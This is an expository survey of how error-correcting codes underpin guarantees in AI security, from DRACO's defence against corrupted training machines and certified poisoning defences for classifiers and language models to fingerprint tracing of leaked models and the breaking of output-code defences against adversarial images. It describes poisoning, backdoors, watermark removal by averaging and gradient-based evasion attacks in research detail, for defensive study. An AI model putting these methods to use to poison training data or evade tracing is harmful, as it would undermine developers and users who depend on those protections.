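A second code can correct those 100 blocks. Treat each of the 10,000 blocks as one large symbol, and let 200 of them hold the check symbols of a Reed–Solomon code. (Each block must hold at least 14 bits of data, because a Reed–Solomon code needs an alphabet at least as large as its number of symbols.) The second code has distance 201, so it corrects any 100 wrong blocks. An attacker would have to ruin 101 blocks with five flips each, and those 505 flips exceed the budget. The check symbols take up 2 per cent of the space, and the resulting guarantee assumes only a limit on the total number of flips. Scattering each codeword's bits according to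 a secret key also makes it harder to target particular blocks, but that defence depends on the key.

A repetition scheme for graphs shows that a budget can sound generous and still be the wrong one. A graph is a network of points and connections, called edges, which some AI models take as input. In *Countering adversarial perturbations in graphs using error correcting codes* (Jabari, 2024), the sender transmits many copies of a graph with some random noise added, and the receiver takes a majority vote on each possible edge. The method assumes no knowledge of the attack, "only that less than half the edges are perturbed". In simulations, it repaired graphs from which an attacker had removed the edges of the most central points.

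But each possible connection is a separate codeword. A graph with 1,000 points has 499,500 possible connections, so 100 copies contain nearly 50 million bits. An attacker can erase one connection by changing at most 50 of those bits, about one in a million. Jabari allows a small fraction of connections to be wrong if the model using the graph can tolerate it. If that fraction is 1 per cent, an attacker who concentrates the changes can reach it by altering only about 0.5 per cent of the bits. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the attacker's changes are independent random flips, and the scheme also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the number of copies. A guarantee based on minimum distance alone needs neither assumption.

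Error correction for internet traffic also has a limit on losses per codeword. Cohen and Appel, in *Specifying and Verifying a Real-World Packet Error-Correction System*, study a program that adds h spare packets to every batch of k data packets and can recover the whole batch if any k of the k + h packets arrive. An attacker who jams h + 1 packets in one batch defeats it, even if few packets are lost overall. The guarantee also requires that packets not arrive too far out of order. Cohen and Appel cite measurements in which packets rarely moved more than 50 places, but warn that these are 15 to 20 years old and that faster networks may reorder packets more.

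Measurements from one kind of machine also may not hold for another. In an earlier report on ordinary processors, 72 to 98 per cent of the corrupted values had just one flipped bit. In the GPU simulations of Tung and colleagues, the share never exceeded 40 per cent. An engineer who based the budget for a GPU on the processor figures would choose a code too weak for most of the errors.

### When the decoder is wrong

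A large distance makes it possible to correct t errors, but a particular decoder may still fail to correct them. LDPC codes usually use a fast decoder that passes estimates back and forth between bits and checks. It does not always find the nearest codeword, and Jia and colleagues note that certain small groups of bits, called trapping sets, play a central role in its failures. Knowing d is therefore not enough to guarantee that such a decoder corrects t errors, and someone has to prove separately how many it always corrects.

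Decoders also have ordinary bugs. In *Verified Erasure Correction in Coq with MathComp and VST*, Cohen, Wang and Appel (2022) examined a Reed–Solomon decoder written in C that engineers had used for more than 25 years. It fills in packets missing at known positions. One step skipped part of the standard method for solving equations. The programmers had marked the omission with the comment "Not done yet!" and did not know whether the decoder would ever need the missing part.

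Cohen, Wang and Appel proved that it never does. A computer checked their proof, which covers both the mathematics and the C code. They also found a bug where, in one case, the program compares an address with the one just before the start of an array. C does not define what should happen then. Current compilers still produce working code, but a future one might not, and until then testing can't reveal the problem.

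Their theorem assumes that every packet marked as received is correct, so it doesn't cover forged packets. It also doesn't cover timing leaks or the program around the decoder, which had serious bugs. Cohen and Appel found that after about two billion packets, a counter overflowed and the program could put packets in the wrong batches. It would then "recover" packets that nobody had sent. They wrote a new version with a larger counter and proved that a close model of it works correctly.

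An attacker who can rewrite the decoder does not need to alter any codeword. Storing the decoder's program in encoded form does not solve this, because whatever decodes that program is open to the same attack.

### Perfect copies of bad data

The last premise is about the purpose of the system. A code preserves whatever data someone encoded, including any mistakes in it. If a model's weights contain a backdoor (hidden behaviour that an attacker planted during training), error-correcting memory will preserve it too. If someone tried to repair the weights by directly changing up to t symbols of a stored codeword, the decoder would restore the old ones.

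Saltzer and colleagues recommend checking at the ends of a process. In their example, the receiving computer writes a file to disk, reads it back and computes a checksum, which the sender compares with that of the original. This would have caught the faulty gateway at M.I.T. and also catches errors on the receiving disk. But if the sender's file was wrong from the start, the two checksums still agree. Similarly, they note that a network can confirm that it delivered a message, but the sender usually wants to know whether the other computer acted on it.

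### What can justify a budget

A defender can check most of these premises by studying the system. The attacker's budget is harder to check because it concerns what an attacker will be able to do in the future. People commonly give four reasons for believing that a budget will hold, and a new method of attack could overturn some more easily than others.

The safest budgets come from the design of the system. If each machine in a training run submits one report, and each report counts as one symbol, then a corrupted machine can spoil only one symbol, however clever its lie. To spoil more symbols, an attacker has to take over more machines or break whatever stops one machine from posing as another. The design does not limit how many machines an attacker can take over, so any assumed limit on that number needs its own justification.

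Physical limits can be very reliable. A scratch two millimetres long, for example, can damage only a limited area of a disc. But many supposed physical limits are only records of what people have managed so far. Rowhammer is an attack that flips bits in memory without directly accessing them. For years, nobody had shown it working on servers with DDR4 error-correcting memory, a common type. Then *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues) demonstrated it on Intel servers. The attack worked on chips already in use, which can't be rewired.

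A budget may also rest on cost, for instance when an attacker has to pay for each extra machine. This basis is weaker because it can fail without any discovery, if the attacker is richer than expected or prices fall. A new method that automates break-ins could also make the hundredth machine almost free once the attacker has the first. But a defender can at least estimate the cost and leave a margin.

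The weakest reason is that larger changes would spoil the result for the attacker. For example, someone who wants to remove a watermark from a text can't replace most of the words without ruining it. Jabari makes a similar argument, that large changes to a graph "are easy to identify", but this is true only if someone inspects the graph. How much an attacker can change without ruining the result depends on the tools available. A person with a thesaurus may spoil an essay by changing a third of its words, while a good language model can change nearly all of them and leave it just as readable. Defenders who use such a budget have to measure it again whenever a better rewriting tool comes out.

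## Guarantees that count participants: corrupted machines, poisoned data and colluding recipients

The participants in a large AI system include machines that compute its updates, people who supply its training data, and organizations that receive copies of the result. If each participant's whole contribution counts as one symbol, the attack budget is measured in participants.

### Corrupted machines in a training run

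Developers usually split training across many machines. In each step, a central machine called the parameter server sends out the model's current weights. Every other machine takes a few training examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to reduce the error on those examples. The server adds up the gradients and updates the weights. A single machine can stop ordinary training from working by sending a huge false gradient, which can pull the sum in any direction.

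*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses coding theory to remove the false gradients completely. It assumes that an attacker controls up to s machines and may have unlimited computing power, know all the data and the defence, and coordinate the false gradients the machines send. The server is honest, and after each step it must have exactly the sum of gradients it would have had without the attacker.

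DRACO uses an allocation table with a row for each machine and a column for each gradient. Ordinary training assigns each gradient to one machine, while DRACO assigns it to 2s + 1. The simplest way to do this is a repetition code, in which the machines form groups of 2s + 1 and every machine in a group computes the same gradients and reports their sum. The server takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the majority reports. For example, to tolerate two corrupted machines out of 45, DRACO can use the five-fold repetition code again, applied to a long list of numbers instead of a bit. The machines form nine groups of five, and each machine computes five gradients instead of one.

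The vote counts identical reports, so honest machines must return exactly the same numbers. This takes some care because computers round decimals and can get different last digits when adding the same numbers in a different order.

Chen and colleagues also give a cyclic code, which works even when the number of machines is not a multiple of 2s + 1. The gradients are arranged in a circle, and each machine reports a single weighted sum of 2s + 1 neighbouring gradients. The weights are chosen so that 2s combinations of the reports equal zero when every report is correct. These combinations work like the parity checks of the (7,4) code, in that any nonzero value comes only from the errors in incorrect reports. The server first shrinks each report to one number by applying random weights to its entries. It then solves a small set of equations to identify the incorrect reports, discards them and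 reconstructs the sum of the gradients from the rest.

This decoder works "with probability 1", because false reports go undetected only if their errors happen to cancel exactly under the random weights. An attacker who knew the weights in advance could design such errors. The server therefore has to draw the weights after the reports arrive, whereas the repetition code needs no randomness.

### Why each gradient needs 2s + 1 copies

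If the server has no information besides the reports, no scheme works with fewer copies. Suppose that only 2s machines compute some gradient g. Consider two training steps, A and B, that are identical except that every entry of g is +1 in A and −1 in B. The correct sums differ, but all the machines that don't compute g send the same reports in both steps.

The 2s machines that compute g can be split into two teams of s. In step A, the attacker controls the first team and makes its machines send what they would honestly send in B. In step B, the attacker controls the second team and makes its machines send what they would honestly send in A. Either way, the server receives B's reports from the first team and A's reports from the second. It cannot tell A from B, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

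This is the same argument used earlier to show that a code with distance 2t cannot correct t errors. Here the honest reports in A and B are the two codewords, and they differ only in the reports of machines that compute g. It also follows that more than half of all the machines must be honest.

### What the copies cost

Chen and colleagues tested DRACO on 45 rented machines and corrupted one, three or five of them, chosen at random in each step. The corrupted machines sent either the true gradient multiplied by −100 or a list in which every number was −100. The main alternative was the geometric median, which replaces the sum with the point that has the smallest total distance to all the reports, so a few wild reports have little influence. DRACO reached the same accuracy between 1.9 and 19 times as fast. Under reversed gradients, DRACO trained an image classifier to at least 90 per cent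 accuracy, a level the median never reached.

For a larger image network, ResNet-152, one step with five corrupted machines took this long, in seconds:

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, repetition code | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |

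The two attacks are crude, but the theorem already covers subtler ones. The experiments mainly measure the defense's overhead. DRACO took a little over twice as long as undefended training, and the slowdown was that small only because these machines spent most of their time communicating. Computation grew almost thirteenfold, roughly what one would expect from doing every computation eleven times. Few developers of large models would accept that much extra computation to guard against five corrupted machines.

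### Fewer copies if the server checks some itself

The proof that 2s + 1 copies are necessary assumes that the server computes no gradients itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) lets the server compute a few and finds that s + 1 copies are then enough. Since at most s machines are corrupted, at least one honest machine computes each gradient, so any wrong value causes a disagreement that the server can then settle.

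A game illustrates the method. Alice, Bob and Carol know eight numbers, each sealed in an envelope, and Dan wants the sum. Two of the three players may lie, and Dan doesn't know which. He asks each for the total. If Alice and Bob give different totals, they must also disagree about the sum of the first four numbers or the sum of the last four. Dan asks about the halves, then a pair, then a single number, and opens that number's envelope. At least one of the two has lied about it and is out of the game. Dan needs to open at most two envelopes, because by then all the remaining players give the same total and one of them is honest. Halving the list this way takes 14 questions, compared with 24 if Dan asked every player for every number.

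In training, the server settles a dispute by computing one gradient itself. Even with 1,024 gradients, halving the set ten times isolates the disputed one. The scheme can tolerate two corrupted machines out of three, which DRACO's majority vote cannot.

Extra copies reduce the server's own work. With s + u copies, it has to compute at most s/u gradients, rounded down. To survive five corrupted machines (s = 5), it could use six copies and compute up to five gradients, seven copies and two gradients, or eight copies and one. With eleven copies, it computes none, as in DRACO. Hofmeister and colleagues proved that no scheme can do better if it divides the machines into groups as DRACO does. However, the server needs access to the training data, and each step takes several rounds of questions.

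Both guarantees count corrupted machines, which is useful only if machines go wrong independently. If every machine runs the same software library and someone has planted a flaw in it, they all compute the same wrong gradient. DRACO's vote then accepts it, and Hofmeister and colleagues' server finds no disagreement to investigate. Running different software on different machines would help, but honest machines would then be less likely to produce the identical numbers that the vote requires. In a project that accepts volunteers' computers, one person can also register many machines, so a single attacker could exceed a limit of five corrupted machines.

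### Poisoned training examples

DRACO does not protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker slips malicious examples into the training set, because the honest machines correctly compute the gradients of those examples too. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against data poisoning with a guarantee stated as a number of training examples.

Levine and Feizi's method divides the training set into m groups, trains a separate model on each group, and has the models vote on every new input. A hash function turns each example into a number that determines its group. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by m and take the remainder. An example's group therefore depends only on the example itself. If they had assigned examples to the groups in rotation, deleting one would have moved all the later ones into different groups.

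Each poisoned example must affect only one model, which is easy to get wrong. Existing code for one of the networks rescaled images using averages over the whole training set, even when it trained on only part of that set. A single poisoned image could then have affected every model slightly, so the researchers recalculated the averages separately for each group of examples. They also sorted the examples in each group and fixed the random seed, because otherwise a model whose data had not changed might have voted differently.

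The certificate follows from the gap in the vote. Suppose the winning answer gets a votes and the runner-up gets b. Adding or removing one example changes one group, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After ρ changes, the winner still has at least a − ρ votes and every rival has at most b + ρ. The answer therefore stays the same if

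2ρ < a − b.

If ties go to the winner, the vote also survives when the two sides are equal. Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 31 vote for cat, 12 for dog and 7 for other animals. Cat leads dog by 19 votes, so inserting or deleting up to nine training examples cannot change the answer. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different group, so the vote is guaranteed to survive only four alterations.

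The defender can calculate this without a clean training set. If the attacker has already inserted up to nine examples and the gap is still 19, the same argument in reverse shows that models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

### Honest models disagree

These 50 votes differ even without an attack, because each model was trained on a different fiftieth of the data. In a repetition code, all 50 would be copies of one symbol, so the majority answer would stay the same after 24 votes were changed.

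Their disagreement uses up distance just as damage to a codeword does. Suppose e models vote for the runner-up and o vote for other answers. The gap is then m − 2e − o, and the condition becomes

2(ρ + e) + o < m.

This is the rule for correcting errors and erasures together in a code with distance m. An honest vote for the runner-up counts the same as an error, and an honest vote for any other answer counts the same as an erasure. In the cat example, honest disagreement uses up 2 × 12 + 7 = 31 of the 50 before any attack.

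Adding models makes a larger certificate possible, but it also leaves each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs:

| Training set | Number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived by at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
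| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

The last column counts only images that the vote classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, a vote of a thousand models gets fewer than half the images right even without an attack. Digits are much easier to classify, so models trained on only 20 examples each can still outvote hundreds of poisoned ones.

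Unlike a code's fixed distance, the size of a certificate varies from input to input, and the defender learns it only after the models have voted on that input. Some inputs get no protection. A certificate guarantees only that a limited amount of poisoned data could not have changed the answer, which may still be wrong.

Models agree more when they can learn from the same data. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images while using only its own group's labels. With a thousand models on CIFAR-10, this raises each model's accuracy from 23 to 76 per cent, and at least half the test images are still classified correctly if the attacker changes 392 labels. The images must be trustworthy, since a poisoned image would reach all thousand models.

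Levine and Feizi also assume that one bad example is enough to flip a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many labels an attacker must change to move each model's vote to each other class. They then find the fewest changes that would alter the models' combined prediction. On CIFAR-10, the median number of changed labels that ten models withstood under this analysis was up to 26.5 per cent higher than for a thousand models whose votes were only counted. Ten models could never withstand more than five changed labels by vote counting alone. However, the exact calculation holds for infinitely wide networks, and the methods available for networks of ordinary size give much looser bounds.

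*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes another extension, which uses each example to train several models and tracks which votes that example could affect. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no defence can beat either voting method by more than a constant factor, provided the voting models learn from their data as efficiently as possible.

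### Voting on what a language model writes

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the method to language models. They made 500 copies of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, and trained each on 100 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the vote pick a different tool, which is almost the maximum that 500 voters can guarantee. The vote chose the correct tool 67 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent before the training. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

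The copies probably agree so well because they all started as the same pretrained model. This shared starting point is also a weakness, because poison in the pretraining data would have reached all 500 copies, and the figure of 249 does not cover that case.

Longer answers are harder to protect. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a passage is guaranteed only if every token in it is. Ghitu and Wicker tested three models, each in 20 versions trained on separate parts of a set of human preferences. If an attacker changes one example, plain voting guarantees only about the first six tokens of an answer, on average. If the attacker changes nine, plain voting guarantees even the first token for only 10 to 46 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off between the leading candidates raises this to 42 to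 62 per cent.

They also tried a real attack that poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data. It succeeded up to 49 per cent of the time against a single model and less than 6 per cent of the time against the vote. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about only one attack. The certificate doesn't apply here, because with that much poisoned data, nearly every voter must have been trained on some of it.

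The budget counts examples, but a defender usually worries about people, and someone who can publish one poisoned web page can probably publish 250. A defender could sort the data by source, so that everything from one website trains the same model and counts once. The attacker would then need 250 websites, which is harder but still possible.

### Recipients who pool their copies

Codes can also help a publisher find out who leaked a film, a program or an AI model. The publisher hides a different codeword in each recipient's copy. If one copy leaks unchanged, its codeword identifies the recipient. But several recipients can compare their copies, see where they differ and mix them into one that matches none of them. The publisher then wants to identify at least one member of the coalition without accusing anyone innocent.

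This is impossible if the coalition can rewrite the marks at will, so the publisher has to assume some limit on what the coalition can do. The usual limit is the marking assumption, introduced by the cryptographers Dan Boneh and James Shaw. Under this assumption, colluders cannot detect a mark where all their copies agree, so they leave it unchanged. The theorem below needs a slightly stronger version, in which every symbol of the leaked copy comes from the same position in some colluder's copy. *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (2010) calls the set of all such mixtures the "envelope". If the symbols are bits and the colluders don't erase any, the two versions are the same.

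Suppose that at most c recipients collude and the code has length n. If

d > n(1 − 1/c²),

then the recipient whose codeword matches the leaked copy in the most positions is always one of the colluders. *Good traceability codes do exist* (2016) traces the idea back to the cryptographers Chor, Fiat and Naor.

The proof counts the positions where each colluder's copy matches the leaked copy. Each of the n symbols in the leaked copy matches at least one colluder's copy, so the counts add up to at least n. At least one of the c colluders therefore has n/c or more matches.

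Wherever an innocent recipient's codeword matches the leaked copy, it also matches the codeword of the colluder who supplied that symbol. Two different codewords agree in at most n − d positions, so the innocent recipient has at most n − d matches through each colluder, and at most c(n − d) in total. The condition on d makes n − d less than n/c², so c(n − d) is less than n/c, and the innocent recipient has fewer matches than the colluder with the most.

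For example, a Reed–Solomon code with 16 symbols per codeword, an alphabet of 16 and four message symbols has 16⁴ = 65,536 codewords, one for each of up to 65,536 recipients. Its distance is 13, and the condition for coalitions of two requires a distance above 12. At least one of the two colluders matches the leaked copy in eight or more positions. An innocent recipient shares at most three positions with each colluder, and so matches the leaked copy in at most 2 × 3 = 6. The publisher can safely accuse anyone with seven or more matches.

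The tracing guarantee holds whether the colluders alternate symbols, toss coins or ask an AI system for the best mixture. An ordinary decoder would not be enough, because if the two copies agree nowhere and each supplies half the symbols, the leaked copy differs from both in eight places, and the code corrects only six errors. The tracing theorem covers this case because the marking assumption restricts which symbols can appear in the leaked copy.

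The second colluder may escape. If one supplies 15 symbols and the other supplies one, the publisher can prove only the first one's guilt.

Tracing larger coalitions reduces the number of recipients a code can serve. With the same length and alphabet, a Reed–Solomon code can serve only 256 recipients if it traces coalitions of three, and only 16 if it traces coalitions of four.

If the publisher plans for two colluders and there are three, it can accuse an innocent recipient, which is the tracing equivalent of a miscorrection. The innocent recipient's codeword can agree with each colluder's codeword in a different set of three positions. If the colluders use those nine symbols and divide the other seven positions among themselves, the innocent recipient has nine matches, and the polynomials can be chosen so that no colluder has more than six. The colluders would need the right codewords to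 do this, but someone who signs up under many names can collect copies until three of them fit.

Staddon, Stinson and Wei (2000), in *Combinatorial properties of frameproof and traceability codes*, distinguish tracing a culprit from the weaker aim of preventing any coalition from framing an outsider. A code might achieve the weaker aim with less distance, but Reed–Solomon codes may guarantee little below the tracing threshold. Fernandez and Urroz (2021), in *A Study of the Separating Property in Reed-Solomon Codes*, found distances at which these codes lack even the separating property, which prevents two coalitions with no member in common from producing the same copy.

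### Tardos codes

As codes get longer, the theorem stops providing a useful number of codewords for their length unless the alphabet has more than c² symbols. Even two colluders require more than four symbols, so a binary alphabet is too small.

In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos found a way to use bits by accepting some chance of error. For each position, the publisher secretly picks a probability p and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. When a copy leaks, the publisher scores every recipient at each position. If the leaked symbol had probability q, a recipient who has the same symbol gains √((1 − q)/q) points, and one who doesn't loses √(q/(1 − q)). For example, when q = 0.1, a recipient gains three points for a match and loses a third of a point for a mismatch.

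An innocent recipient's gains and losses cancel on average, since 0.1 × 3 equals 0.9 × ⅓, so the score stays around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of positions. The colluders' combined score keeps growing, because every leaked symbol came from one of them. The publisher accuses anyone whose score passes a threshold and can make a false accusation as unlikely as desired by setting the threshold high and using a long enough code. But *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* (2009) points out that the probability of accusing an innocent person is never zero. The guarantee also requires the publisher to keep the probabilities secret until the copy leaks, whereas a code that relies on distance alone needs no such secrecy.

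A stricter assumption about how colluders mix their copies allows a stronger guarantee. If they average their copies, as they might with images, the average can reveal how many of them had a 1 in each position. *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting* (2025) gives codes that then identify every colluder, as long as their number stays within the limit. This guarantee does not cover unknown methods of mixing.

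### Tracing shared AI models

A developer can hide marks in a language model's behaviour. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) train a model to give an unusual but sensible response to certain secret questions. Each question and its response form one fingerprint. Earlier methods could add a few hundred fingerprints before the model got noticeably worse. The new method added 24,576 to the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss in performance.

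Each copy gets a random selection of the fingerprints so that leaks can be traced. When a suspicious service shows a fingerprint, every copy that contains it gets a point, and the copy with the most points is the suspect. In simulations with 2,048 copies and coalitions of three, each fingerprint went to about 24 per cent of the copies. Tracing was almost perfect once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy.

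A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose the three colluders run all three models and refuse to answer whenever the models disagree. They still answer the questions whose fingerprints are in all three copies, which is about 29 of the 2,048 (2,048 × 0.243³). Each colluder's copy contains all 29, while an innocent copy contains about seven of them.

The proof relies on a version of the marking assumption that Nasery and colleagues call "unanimous response", which says that if all the colluders' models give the same answer, the coalition must give it too. The number of fingerprints that the proof requires grows in proportion to 2ᴷKᴷ⁺¹, where K is the number of colluders, so going from three colluders to five multiplies it by more than 700. Nasery and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because a coalition of five has to run five models for every question. That is true of the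 attacks they tested, but colluders can also average the weights of their models into a single model, which takes no more computation to run than any other copy.

Averaging is a serious problem in federated learning, where organizations such as hospitals train a model together without sharing their data. A central machine, the aggregator, combines their updates and can put a different watermark in each participant's copy. The marks are the labels that a copy gives to certain trigger images. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that averaging two such copies erased most of the marks but kept the classifier accurate. The averaged model often gave a trigger a label that neither copy had given it, which the marking assumption rules out.

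Their remedy is to simulate this attack during training. While adding the watermarks, the aggregator averages pairs of copies and adjusts both the models and the trigger images until the averages keep one of the two labels. A Tardos code that uses the class labels as its alphabet then traces the colluders. With 20 participants and 250 triggers, tracing never missed a coalition of two in 100 random trials at the end of training. It also caught every coalition of five on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but missed 54 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Tracing was mostly as successful when colluders took whole layers from different copies instead of averaging, although the training had not included that attack.

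The tracing is therefore only partly proven to work. The Tardos threshold limits false accusations whatever the colluders do, provided that the triggers are independent of the labels. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues admit that adjusting the triggers may break this condition. They tested it by allowing a false accusation rate of 10 per cent, and the measured rate stayed below that. Catching the colluders also depends on the marking assumption, and the only evidence for it is that it mostly held for the trained models in tests.

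A thief can also take a copy before training ends. On CIFAR-100, a model stolen after 250 of the 1,500 training rounds was 68.9 per cent accurate, compared with 70.2 per cent at the end. Tracing with the final triggers missed 72 per cent of the pairs who averaged copies from round 250, and all groups of five that did the same. Tracing with triggers saved from that round missed 8 per cent of the pairs and 82 per cent of the groups of five.

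Recipients can also damage marks that are the same in all their copies, without knowing where the marks are. Nasery and colleagues put 8,192 fingerprints in a model and found that some ordinary further training, not intended to remove them, erased up to 40 per cent. They leave further training combined with collusion to future work. A publisher can add spare fingerprints to make up for such losses, but has to estimate from experiments how many are needed.

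Counting recipients raises the same difficulty as counting machines. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues note that one participant could pose as two to get two copies, and their scheme also needs an aggregator that never helps the colluders. A security hole in software that many recipients use is worse for the publisher, because a thief who exploits it can take a copy from every careless recipient. The marks will correctly identify the recipients whose copies the thief used, but those recipients are all victims.

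## Output codes for classifiers: when the distance is measured in the wrong place

An attacker who takes over one machine in a DRACO training run corrupts one symbol. Error-correcting output codes apply the same arithmetic to a group of image classifiers, counting each classifier's answer as one symbol. But an attacker who alters the image changes the input to every classifier at once.

### A codeword for each class

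The computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri proposed output codes in 1991, as a way to sort inputs into many classes using classifiers that only answer 0 or 1. The designer gives each class a codeword and trains one binary classifier for each position. To classify a new image, the system puts the answers together into a string and picks the class with the nearest codeword. Here is a code for four classes:

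| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Cat | 00000 |
| Dog | 11100 |
| Horse | 00111 |
| Frog | 11011 |

The first classifier learns to answer 1 for dogs and frogs and 0 for cats and horses. The minimum distance is 3, so the system tolerates one wrong answer. If a photograph of a cat produces 00100, the nearest codeword is still 00000, the codeword for cat. An ordinary classifier has one output per class, so each codeword contains a single 1. That code has a minimum distance of 2, so it can't correct even one wrong answer.

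*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) proposed such codes as a defence against adversarial examples. An attacker can fool an ordinary network by changing one output, but would have to change several outputs of a coded one. The binary classifiers also learn different tasks, so an image that fools one should be less likely to fool the rest.

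Their best design for ten classes used 16 bits. Any two of its codewords differ in eight places, so the code corrects three wrong bits. No 16-bit code for ten classes has a larger minimum distance. Each bit separates at most 25 of the 45 pairs of classes, which it does by splitting the classes five and five. Across 16 bits, pairs therefore differ in at most 16 × 25 / 45, or about 8.9, places on average, so the closest pair can differ in at most eight.

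On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the coded classifier was right 57.4 per cent of the time under attacks that changed no colour value by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 255. C&W, a strong standard attack, fooled an ordinary network every time but fooled the coded one only 29 per cent of the time. NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published the work, called the results "very promising" in its summary of the reviews.

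### The attacks of 2020

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that, in the published figures, the classifier still got nearly 40 per cent of images right when the attacker could change every colour value by 0.5. Changes of that size can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and then no classifier can do better than chance, which is 10 per cent here. The attacks must have missed some adversarial examples.

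The fault was in the last few steps of the program, which squashed each output into a fixed range and then took logarithms. This caused rounding errors that made the gradients useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps and gave the attack a more stable measure of success, which brought accuracy below 20 per cent. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points, and kept any attempt that worked. This brought accuracy below 5 per cent, with the same limit of 0.031.

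In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) took on the harder task of making the classifier choose a particular wrong class. They gave each bit its own branch of the network, although the branches shared their first six layers. Their attack pushes the outputs towards the target class's codeword, always working on the output furthest from its value in that codeword.

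The attack succeeded on 98.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 93.3 per cent of traffic signs, which had 32 classes and a 32-bit code. The typical change in both cases was about 3 steps out of 255 per colour value. The defence worked better on handwritten digits, where the attack succeeded 72.3 per cent of the time and the typical change was about 19 steps. The C&W attack, adapted to the code, succeeded on only 42.3 per cent of the traffic signs, so a tester who used only that attack would have greatly overrated the defence.

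Verma and Swami had also found that the coded network tended to have low confidence on adversarial images, which might have helped a defender spot them. Zhang and colleagues overcame this by altering the images slightly more. With changes of a little over 4 steps, the CIFAR-10 network gave the wrong class an average probability of 0.993, compared with 0.908 for the right class on unaltered images.

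### How many answers one change can flip

This is consistent with the theorem about codes, which guarantees that the nearest codeword is the right one if at most three of the 16 answers are wrong. But the designer chose a distance between strings of answers, while the attacker's limit is a distance between images. The attack changes symbols in the codeword, as the earlier argument requires, but nothing limits how many symbols one small change to the image can flip.

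Classifiers that share layers are especially likely to fail together, because an attacker who distorts a shared feature misleads all the classifiers that use it. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, measured this by varying how many binary classifiers shared the same early layers. The table gives the accuracy of each design on CIFAR-10 under the most successful of several attacks limited to 0.031:

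| Bits | Distance | Wrong answers corrected | Four classifiers share layers | Two share layers | None share layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 | 16 | 7 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 64 | 32 | 15 | 5.6% | 12.0% | 23.6% |

With separate classifiers, raising the number of wrong answers the code could correct from three to fifteen made the system slightly worse. Separating the classifiers mattered far more than increasing that number. When four of them shared layers, the most common number of wrong answers under attack was d, as happens when an attack moves the output all the way to another class's codeword. With separate classifiers, the number of wrong answers was often closer to the minimum needed to fool the system.

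Philippon and Gagné suspect that the longer codes did no better because their columns were more alike. A code can have a respectable minimum distance even if some of its columns are identical. The four-class code above is an extreme case, since its first two columns are identical and two classifiers therefore learn to separate dogs and frogs from the rest. An image of a cat that fools one will probably fool the other too. The string is then 11000, which the system decodes as "dog".

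### A radius for the whole decision

To get a guarantee about images, the defender needs both the code and a proof about each classifier. Suppose that classifier i provably gives the same answer for every change to the image smaller than a radius rᵢ, and that all the classifiers' answers on the unaltered image match the winning codeword. Let r₍₁₎, r₍₂₎ and so on be the radii from smallest to largest.

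If the change is smaller than r₍ₜ₊₁₎, only the t classifiers with the smallest radii can possibly flip. The code corrects t wrong answers, so the decision stays the same. The certified radius of the whole system is therefore at least

R = r₍ₜ₊₁₎.

The defender assigns a radius of zero to a classifier that disagrees with the winning codeword before the attack, because that classifier already uses up one of the t errors. The defender can do this without knowing the true class. The protected answer may still be wrong, as with the votes on poisoned data.

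*A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses much the same argument for a weighted vote. It sorts the voters by certified radius and finds how far the image can move before the vote could change.

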